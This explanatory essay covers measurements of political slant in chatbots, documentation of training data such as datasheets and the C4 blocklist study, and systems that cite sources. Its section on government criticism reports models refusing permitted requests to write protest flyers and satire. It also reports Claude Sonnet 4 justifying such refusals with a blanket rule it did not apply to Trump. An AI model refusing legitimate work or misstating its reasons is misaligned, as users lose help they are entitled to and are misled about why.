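The laboratories' own tests mostly measure whether a model helps opposing sides equally. Anthropic has reported political bias for its models since February 2025, using pairs of requests that take opposing sides on the same topic. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the act weakens healthcare. The test checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the model refuses.

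In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic had trained Claude for even-handedness and written it into the system prompt, so Claude's score partly measures how well it learned a trait its maker chose. OpenAI said that GPT-5 showed less political bias in its own testing than any of its earlier models.

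A good score on paired requests turns out to say little about the advice a user will get. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. They first made each model pick a side, and treated that choice as its position. In fresh conversations they then asked it to argue for a given side, or to help a user who was leaning one way. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that the reply favored the side the model had picked. If *s*₁ is the score when the user leans toward that side and *s*₂ the score when the user leans against it, then

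influence of the model's position = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

influence of the request = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

A model that always goes along with the user scores +4 and −4 on two opposite requests, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the request has an influence of 4. A model that argues for the same side whatever the user asks scores +4 both times, so its own position has an influence of 4 and the request has an influence of 0. When the task was to argue for a side, all six models behaved almost exactly like the first. The influence of the request averaged 3.87, so all six would pass a test of paired requests.

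On public policy, the same models behaved very differently when a user wanted help thinking a question through. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in roughly 88% of their replies. When forced to choose, though, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

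The slant can also show in what the models criticize. When a user raised a question as a hypothetical and leaned against the side the model picked when forced to choose, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned toward the model's side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose any view of its own. A forced choice is a crude way to establish a position, and Sonnet's weak choices may not amount to one, but the gap is hard to explain if the positions had no effect on the replies.

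### What readers perceive

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer showed Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked which way the answers leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people gave 180,126 ratings, and both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

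Because the parties agreed, this result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint, although they did not agree on every topic. Stanford GSB, where Hall works, reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The method's weakness is that it measures perception. If one party is right about a factual question, readers may mark an accurate answer as slanted because it sounds like that party. They also can't easily notice when an answer leaves out a relevant fact.

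### Refusals to criticize governments

Chatbots can also show slant by refusing requests. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), a July Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China. The story was based on the Oversight Board's study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up, and it included a Meta model among those it tested.

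The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Ten models received seven requests about each target, five times over, in March 2026. After technical failures, this left 13,524 responses. Two of the requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The average hides large differences between models:

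| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some models justified refusals with rules they did not apply elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it made no such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five requested flyers against Trump.

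The Board sees a risk that chatbots are extending repressive speech laws to free countries, and notes that it sent its requests from Australia. This criticism may be a little unfair, because a model reached through a programming interface normally receives only the text of the request, and the flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Bangkok, where a flyer against the king can lead to prison. Refusals were more common for flyers than for limericks, which fits this explanation. But concern for the user's safety doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, where criticism of the government is legal. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Perhaps some models' refusals depend on how contentious a place is in their training text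 as well as on its laws. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

Requests for opinions produced more mixed results. The models refused 41% of them for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The second result is less concerning given that 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive ones. DeepSeek-V3's answers about China are harder to excuse because all 60 were favorable. The study used only English prompts and tested the underlying models without the filters and system prompts of finished chatbots.

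### The same question in another language

A government can also influence chatbots without regulating them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, all translated into one language, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, as expected by chance. With another model as the judge, the figure for questions about Chinese politics was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

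Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more chatbots tended to favor its government when prompted in its own language rather than in English. This correlation doesn't show that press control is the cause, since ordinary writers may be more patriotic in their own language even without a censor. To narrow down the cause, the researchers looked at China in more detail and found state-scripted text in training data. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to the Associated Press. The models are now old, though the researchers say they replicated the main comparisons with models current at publication.

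A favorable answer can still be accurate, and the English answers used as a baseline are not a neutral standard. In the Associated Press's example, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" Many readers will find the Chinese answer evasive, but comparing the two answers can't show which is right.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Waight and colleagues cite research in which models answered the same factual question inconsistently in different languages, though answers were more consistent between languages that share vocabulary. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so some users must be getting worse information because of the language they write in. Speakers of languages with little training text are most likely to be affected, but inconsistency alone doesn't prove this.

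Quality can also vary with a speaker's politics. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Lerner and Yvon, who had chatbot models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches from the traditional parties of left and right better than those from the radical left, the far right and the Greens. A simple left-right score would not show this pattern, since the parties with worse translations are on both sides.

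### A preference for existing policy

Some slant favors existing policies rather than a political party. In October 2026, Wynes, Shah and Milardović published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. They gave six chatbots 24 policy dilemmas, each with a trade-off that ran from 1% to 100%, and described each plan once as new and once as already in place, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that when asked whether to go ahead, the chatbots agreed 70% of the time if the plan already existed and 34% if it was new. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) adds that differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so they seem to share this bias.

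In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot recommends keeping it.

Some caution about change is sensible, because an existing policy may have survived objections that the prompt doesn't mention, but it's less clear that this could justify doubling the rate of approval. Chatbots may also simply tend to answer "no", which would produce both answers about the turbines. 404 Media describes an experiment that asked whether someone was wrong to do something, and then whether they were wrong not to do it. People's answers leaned toward one word by 4.6 percentage points on average, while four models leaned toward "no" by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Advice on recipes and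 home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

Where a bias toward existing policy occurs, it favors whichever side wrote the current law. A model can therefore give green or left-wing answers to a questionnaire and still advise a government to keep a high-emission policy.

### Whether balance is the right goal

People who see slant as a defect to remove can argue that users tend to expect more objectivity from a chatbot than from a person, and are unlikely to notice a slant that the chatbot doesn't disclose. They can also argue that if one instruction can reduce the slant that both parties perceive, leaving it in place looks like a choice. The American government has adopted this view in its rules for the AI it buys, and *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement against "ideologically motivated distortions" in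 answers to factual questions.

The objection to balance is that it can be false. An answer that gave three paragraphs to each side of whether vaccines cause autism would do well on even-handedness, and readers might well rate it as neutral, but it would mislead them, because vaccines don't cause autism. Gemini's 2024 images of racially mixed soldiers were a similar mistake. It is also unclear who should decide what counts as balanced. Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the federal demand for AI without ideological bias doesn't explain how to measure that bias or avoid sliding into censorship.

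Each side is right about a different kind of question. When a question has a factual answer, the standard should be accuracy, even if the truth suits one party. When it depends on values, helping both sides equally has little downside, and neither does admitting to a lean. Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on what it does to employment and partly on how much one cares about the people who gain and the people who lose. None of the measures described here separates the two parts, so a chatbot whose measured slant falls may have become fairer, or it may have stopped mentioning evidence that one side dislikes.

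## The case for documenting training data

Researchers found nearly all the biases described so far by testing finished models, many of which already had millions of users. Supporters of documentation think this is too late. With a record of the training data, people could catch some faults before anyone used the model, and would know where to look when others turned up. Three proposals from 2018 turned this idea into forms a developer could fill in. They all predate ChatGPT and were mostly designed for much smaller datasets.

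### Data statements

A language system tends to work worse for people who speak or write differently from the people in its training data. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) call this emergent bias because it appears when people use a system on a population it wasn't built for. They distinguish this from pre-existing bias, which comes from the prejudices of the people who wrote the text. To reduce both, they propose a **data statement**, which describes whose language a dataset contains.

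A full data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts and identifies their language variety, which should be more specific than "English". It lists the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers and of the annotators who labeled the text. It also covers the texts' time, place, audience, genre and topic. Anyone who later uses the dataset in a paper includes a summary of the statement in 60 to 100 words.

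Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for about 19,000 tweets that annotators had labeled for hate speech. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Of the sixteen expert annotators, thirteen were women and twelve had Danish as their only native language. A developer who wanted to moderate an American forum could learn from the statement that many of the examples of sexism came from quarrels about a cooking show, and that Danish-speaking feminists had labeled many of them.

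According to Bender and Friedman, knowing the source of the training data was key to diagnosing bias in at least one real case. A program that judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews rated Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings. It relied on numerical representations of words learned from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words.

Bender and Friedman's other main example is a hypothetical hospital in Abuja that adopts American software to scan tweets for signs of infectious disease. The software performs badly because one component, trained on edited American and British text, discards much Nigerian English as "not English". They argue that a data statement for that component would have let the hospital's IT staff spot the mismatch. This is somewhat optimistic about how many IT departments read the documentation of third-party components.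 They accept, though, that data statements are only infrastructure for reducing bias and that somebody still has to act on them.

### Datasheets

In the electronics industry, even a cheap capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) proposed the same for data. Its **datasheet** is a list of questions in seven sections that cover a dataset from planning to upkeep.

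To show how it works, they filled in datasheets for two existing datasets. The shortened answers below are for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news-site photographs that researchers released in 2007 for work on face recognition.

| Section | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make it? | To study whether software can tell if two uncontrolled photos show the same person |
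| Composition | Does it identify subpopulations? | Not at release; a later study counted 77.5% male and 83.5% White subjects |
| Collection process | Did the people in it consent? | No; the photos came from public news sources |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | What did the creators do to the raw data? | Software detected faces, a person deleted its mistakes, and captions supplied the names |
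| Uses | Are there tasks it should not be used for? | High-stakes ones, such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | Is there a license? | No; the newspapers hold the copyright, and the creators ask users to cite their paper |
| Maintenance | Is there an erratum? | Yes, on the dataset's website |

The answer on composition is the most useful one for fairness. A face recognition system could score well on this dataset while doing badly on Black women, and a buyer who had read the datasheet would know to ask about that. Some answers are debatable, but readers can challenge them because they are in writing. Under "Uses", for example, Gebru and colleagues call the risk of harm minimal because the photographs were already public, though some of the people in them might disagree.

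Gebru and colleagues' other example is a set of 2,000 movie reviews. Several answers on its form are "Unknown", including when the reviews were collected and by whom, partly because Gebru and colleagues filled it in years later. They want creators to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and they oppose automating the answers because much of the form's purpose is to make creators reflect. When product teams at two large technology companies tried the form, they tended to skip the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions through the other sections.

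### Model cards

A datasheet describes the data that go into a model. A **model card** describes the finished model in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, give it nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as demographic groups, that may affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
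- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The central requirement is that developers report results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why by citing a failed 1976 lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, and others brought against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men.

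One of their sample cards covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", and a later version did much better. The developers found this through a counterfactual test, in which they inserted different identity terms into the same sentences. A model card is therefore partly a report on tests of a model's behavior, and such testing is the rival remedy.

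A model card can contain very little about training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn in their template that this section "may not be possible to provide in practice", for example when the data are proprietary. The card for the toxicity classifier describes its data only as proprietary and including comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which crowdworkers labeled as toxic or not. In such cases, Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least the basic proportions of different groups in the data. They also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty.

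### The argument for collecting less

Developers' datasets were meanwhile growing quickly. Google's BERT, from 2019, learned from 16 gigabytes of text, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, learned from 570. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that this was a mistake. The title refers to their view that a language model recombines the forms of words without access to their meaning, but their argument about data doesn't depend on that view. It goes roughly as follows:

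1. **Web text over-represents some voices.** The text for GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people off the large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find the small blogs and forums where they go instead.
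2. **Size does not ensure diversity.** A larger crawl still misses people who are offline or hard to find, and filters then remove more of them. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text with a classifier that favored pages resembling GPT-2's data, Wikipedia and books. Nobody measured what else it threw out.
3. **Nobody can check undocumented data.** Without a record of what a dataset contains, people can't trace a model's faults to it or hold anyone responsible. Developers who collect first and plan to document later build up what Bender and colleagues call "documentation debt", and may end up with a dataset too large to document at all.
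4. **So developers should collect only what they can document.** They should include the cost of documentation in the budget from the start, and let that budget limit the size of the dataset.

Bender and colleagues think testing the model itself is valuable but cannot find every problem. Tests often rely on automated classifiers that are themselves biased, and they cite research in which the toxicity classifier from Mitchell and colleagues' example gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalized groups. Testers must also know in advance which groups to test for, and most start from the categories of American law, which may miss groups that matter elsewhere. Finally, testers must define a harmful answer, which means taking a side on questions that society is still arguing about, such as what counts as sexual harassment.

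The first two premises are well supported as claims about who writes the web. Bender and colleagues also make the stronger claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. Surveys of who uses Reddit can't establish that, because young men don't all hold the same views.

The conclusion also requires a comparison of harms and benefits, which the premises don't include. A developer could accept all three premises and still decide that a huge, partly documented dataset is worth having, because models trained on more text tend to be more capable. Bender and colleagues would probably answer that the developer gets the benefit of the larger dataset while other people bear the harm. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much capability is worth giving up for better documentation.

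### What documentation found in C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train the model T5. They dropped very short pages and pages that software could not confidently identify as English. They also dropped any page containing a word from a blocklist of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

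Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" also examines which varieties of English were filtered out of the C4 dataset. It uses a model trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data, to classify each page by the variety of English it most resembled.

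| Variety of English | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

A page in African American English was nearly seven times as likely to be removed as one in White-aligned English. This may be partly because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

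By the same figures, the blocklist was not the main reason for the shortage, and C4 would have contained very little African American English even without it. About 256,000 of the 365 million remaining pages (0.07%) were classified as being in the dialect. If these are the 58% that survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, or 0.11% of 395 million. Either the dialect was already very rare in the crawl and in what the earlier filters kept, or the program used to identify it, which was trained on tweets, misses much of it on web pages.

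The blocklist also removed many pages that were not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample that the researchers read themselves, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

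Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with blocklists. They expect models trained on C4 to work worse for the people whose text is missing from it, but they did not test this. They also did not show that patterns in the data caused any model's bias.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora: A Case Study on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* argues that documentation should cover where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters, including the blocklist, removed. Just over half the pages in a sample of the corpus, known as C4, were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a rough guide to who wrote a page, because many sites use servers abroad. The largest single source was Google's patent site, where some of the text is machine translated.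 C4 also contained answers to some of the tests used to evaluate models, including about a quarter of the reference summaries in one test. A model trained on C4 could do well on that test by copying what it had seen.

### Description and access

Google's researchers had already disclosed the blocklist. A month before Dodge and colleagues published their results, Bender and colleagues predicted from that description alone that it would suppress online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. They were right about the direction of the effect, but they did not mention dialect, and they could not measure how much text the blocklist had removed without the pages themselves.

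A description of a dataset lets an outsider judge whether the data suit a purpose. A hospital, for example, could learn from a good description which languages the dataset covers, when its creators collected the text and which filters they used. But the hospital could not tell from the description alone whether it is true, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. The data cards in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for rating how open a model is, should cover a dataset's features, intended uses and method of collection, but a developer could write such a card without letting anyone see the data.

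*Access* lets an outsider check the description and ask questions that the creators never considered. *Data Caricatures* searched for African American Language in twelve open datasets, more than 16 terabytes compressed, on a computer with only 20 processor cores. It had to leave out portions of two collections that were restricted for copyright reasons.

Datasets also vary in how easy they are to access. Google had published the programs for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues released downloadable copies and a public search index. They also released the versions from before the filtering. With only the filtered version, an outsider could have counted how little African American English C4 contains but not how much the blocklist had removed.

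A dataset needs a description even when the data itself is available, because readers can't tell from four hundred billion words of text why somebody chose them or whether the people who wrote them agreed to their use.

### Data too large to read

The most obvious objection is that nobody can describe web-scale data by hand. Someone who read 250 tokens a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 5,200 years to finish C4, which is small by current standards. Many documentation questions also cannot be answered for web text. Bender and Friedman, Gebru and colleagues, and Dodge and colleagues all acknowledge that information about the people who wrote the text is often unavailable.

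Developers may not make the effort that even short documents require. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) names effort as an important reason few people follow the standards. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than 20% of the cards filled in the section on risks, limitations and biases. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) found plenty of useful information in 20 model cards and datasheets chosen as good examples, but also repetition and uneven detail.

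Supporters of documentation reply that computers can do the counting. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) says that creators of large datasets usually explain how they made them but don't document what is in them. It introduces tools for counting and searching the contents of very large collections. Using such tools is compatible with Gebru and colleagues' opposition to automated datasheets if software measures the contents and people explain their choices. Letting software write the explanations as well is riskier. Appel warns that automated documentation often introduces errors, though even that may be better than none.

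When developers release both a model and its training data, outsiders can look for the source of a particular answer. The Allen Institute for AI releases both for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for tracing the models' output. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the program splits an answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. It searches quickly by using a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the training text, so doubling the data adds only about one step to a search. The program then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

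Because this method needs exact matches, small changes defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it trailed another method by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. This weakness probably matters more for bias than for facts, because a model can pick up a stereotype from thousands of sentences without copying any of them, leaving no matching passage to find. Even an exact match shows only that the words were in the training data, since the model might have produced them without seeing them there.

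Automated analysis also has some of the weaknesses that Bender and colleagues found in tests of a model's output. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a classifier whose categories came from the American census. A prejudice that nobody thinks to search for will go unnoticed in the data, as it would in a chatbot's answers. But examining the data can reveal some things that questioning a chatbot can't. A tester might notice that a model handles African American English badly, but would need the pages from before the filtering to tell whether a blocklist had removed 42% of the examples or the crawler had never found them.

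## The case for answers that cite their sources

A record of the training data shows what a model learned from, but it's little help to someone who wants to check whether a chatbot's answer is true. That person needs a source for that answer. Supporters of cited answers think chatbots should routinely provide one, as a good encyclopedia article does.

### What a citation is for

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compares the two tools then available for answering a question. A search engine points to pages that may contain the answer and leaves the reader to find it. A language model writes the answer but can't point to the documents behind it, because it learns claims from its training text without learning which documents made them.

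Metzler and colleagues, who worked at Google, use the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns a list of pages, while a language model returns a fluent paragraph that gives no sense of how authoritative or complete it is. The researchers wanted a system that would write the paragraph with references for both the benefits and the risks. They also wanted its answers to be unbiased and to cover controversial topics fairly, but listed these as separate goals that references alone would not achieve.

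Most obviously, a reference lets the reader check the claim. Even a reader who never opens the link can judge the claim by its source. An article from Stanford HAI illustrates this with a model's answer about Stanford University, which a reader would trust more if the source were Wikipedia than if it were *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The source also provides context, such as what a date refers to. Stanford was founded in 1885 but enrolled its first students in 1891, so a year alone could mislead a reader who wanted the other date.

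*Citation* (Huang and Chang, 2023) adds credit and accountability to the reasons for citing sources. When a chatbot repeats a finding without a source, the people who made the finding get no credit, and if what it repeats is harmful, nobody can tell who first said it. Huang and Chang's example of a biased claim is "Women are better suited for caregiving roles than men." They argue that if the chatbot begins with "According to" and a reference, readers won't mistake the claim for the model's own opinion.

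This is the least convincing part of Huang and Chang's case. The stereotype reaches the reader whether or not the answer cites a source, and a citation may make it look respectable. They partly concede this, warning that a citation can look like an endorsement and suggesting that the system also revise answers it detects as biased. Citations make biased claims easier to trace, but removing those claims requires another method.

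Citations also help developers evaluate a chatbot's answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, point out that it is very hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, and much easier to judge whether a given passage supports it. A rater with no medical training can't say whether red wine affects the heart, but can check whether a paragraph supports that claim. Raters should also agree more often about whether a passage supports a claim, which makes their judgments more useful for training.

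### What a single answer hides

*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), the best-known reply to Metzler and colleagues, agrees that readers should know where information comes from. But it argues that a system that writes one answer is often the wrong tool, even if the answer has links.

In one of Shah and Bender's examples, a tenant asks who can help them avoid eviction. The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. A list of results shows this variety, but a chatbot may blend several pages into one paragraph and link to one or two of them, so the tenant wouldn't see the range of options. Shah and Bender also object that nothing in the design they were criticizing ensured that the linked page matched the text.

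Bender gave another example to the University of Washington (2022). A friend waited on hold for a long time to speak to an advice nurse, who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. A person might have asked about the plan first, and a website with a list of links would have made the different plans easy to see.

Shah and Bender apply the same reasoning to bias. Search engines have long returned results that confirm racist stereotypes, but a reader with a page of links can at least ask who wrote each result and what is missing. They argue that a single answer in a confident, disembodied voice gives the reader less to question. Some questions also contain a prejudice that citing a source would not fix. In 2021, Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, which some 40 million people speak, when it should not have accepted the question's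 premise.

Some of this criticism is out of date, since a current chatbot can ask which health plan the user has, or list several organizations with a link to each. But the eviction example still shows a real limit of citations, because they show where a sentence came from but not what else the search found. Shah and Bender want search systems both to display sources prominently and to document the collections they draw on.

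### Three ways to produce a reference

Most systems that cite sources **retrieve first** and write from what they find. A typical system works as follows:

1. It sends the user's question, or a query based on it, to a search engine.
2. It divides the pages it finds into short passages and ranks them by relevance.
3. It gives the model the best passages, each with a number, along with the question.
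4. The model writes an answer and puts the number of a passage after each statement it attributes to that passage.
5. The product turns the numbers into links.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that retrieved 30 passages of about 100 tokens each from Wikipedia and gave the model the best five. Because the model reads the passages before it answers, they can correct an error or supply recent news, but the model can still answer from what it learned in training.

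The opposite order is to **write first and search afterwards**. The model answers from its parameters, and the system then picks out the statements that need a source, searches for a page that supports each one and adds the link. The Gemini app's similar "double-check" feature highlights parts of a finished answer and shows related results from Google Search. This approach can expose an error if the search finds nothing or a contradiction. But a page found afterwards can't have influenced the answer, and Metzler and colleagues warn that separating the writing from the citing can produce references that don't fit the text. Huang and Chang suggest doing both, with the system retrieving pages before writing and checking the citations afterwards.

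Neither approach identifies the training text behind an answer the model produces from its parameters. That text is difficult to identify because training keeps no record of which document changed which parameter, and a single sentence may draw on thousands of documents. One option is to put source labels in the training text and train the model to reproduce them. Huang and Chang cite a 2022 attempt by Taylor and colleagues that covered only academic references and was often inaccurate.

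OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's tool, instead **matches the finished answer to the training text**. It finds the longest word-for-word matches and keeps those with the least probable combinations of words, since a long or unusual phrase is more informative than a common one like "on the other hand". It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by how relevant their wording is to the whole conversation. The process takes about 4.5 seconds, although the largest model it covers has 4.6 trillion tokens of training data.

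In one example of OLMoTrace's use, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool shows documents containing those words, often with the address of the original web page. This can help a reader check the fact. However, Liu, Blanton and colleagues, who built the tool, warn against treating the documents as citations, as supporting evidence or as the cause of the answer. A document may even be a work of fiction.

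Exact matches are also scarce when a model makes a judgment. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers about moral questions and found little matching text in any language. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in the decision itself. (The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so it would have few matches in any case.)

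OLMoTrace combines the two remedies, because only someone with the complete training data can run it. A company that keeps its data secret can still link its answers to live web pages.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two research systems from before ChatGPT showed that developers could train a model to cite its sources. For WebGPT, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from those passages.

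OpenAI first trained WebGPT to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations in which people used the browser to answer questions, mostly from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. For each new question, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

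Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They also preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, even though Nakano and colleagues had removed the references so that raters wouldn't know which answer was which. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 without the browser but worse than people.

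DeepMind's GopherCite followed three months later. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wanted to spare readers from searching through a linked page. The system sent the question to Google, and a 280-billion-parameter model used the results to write an answer with a supporting quotation. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared in the source, so the model could not invent one.

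Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. A reward model was trained on these ratings and chose among as many as 64 candidate answers. On 115 factual questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for reference answers people had prepared. On 121 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, the figure was 67%. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

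The results on TruthfulQA were much worse. Raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative, almost the same as the 21% for the underlying model without citations. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, which does support the answer in a way. Menick and colleagues note that a true answer would have been harder to support, because few pages state that Red Bull doesn't cause wings to grow.

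WebGPT may have done better on this test because OpenAI told its raters to value trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite relied on whatever Google returned, but the systems differed in too many other ways to be sure. WebGPT also had failures, such as telling a user that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

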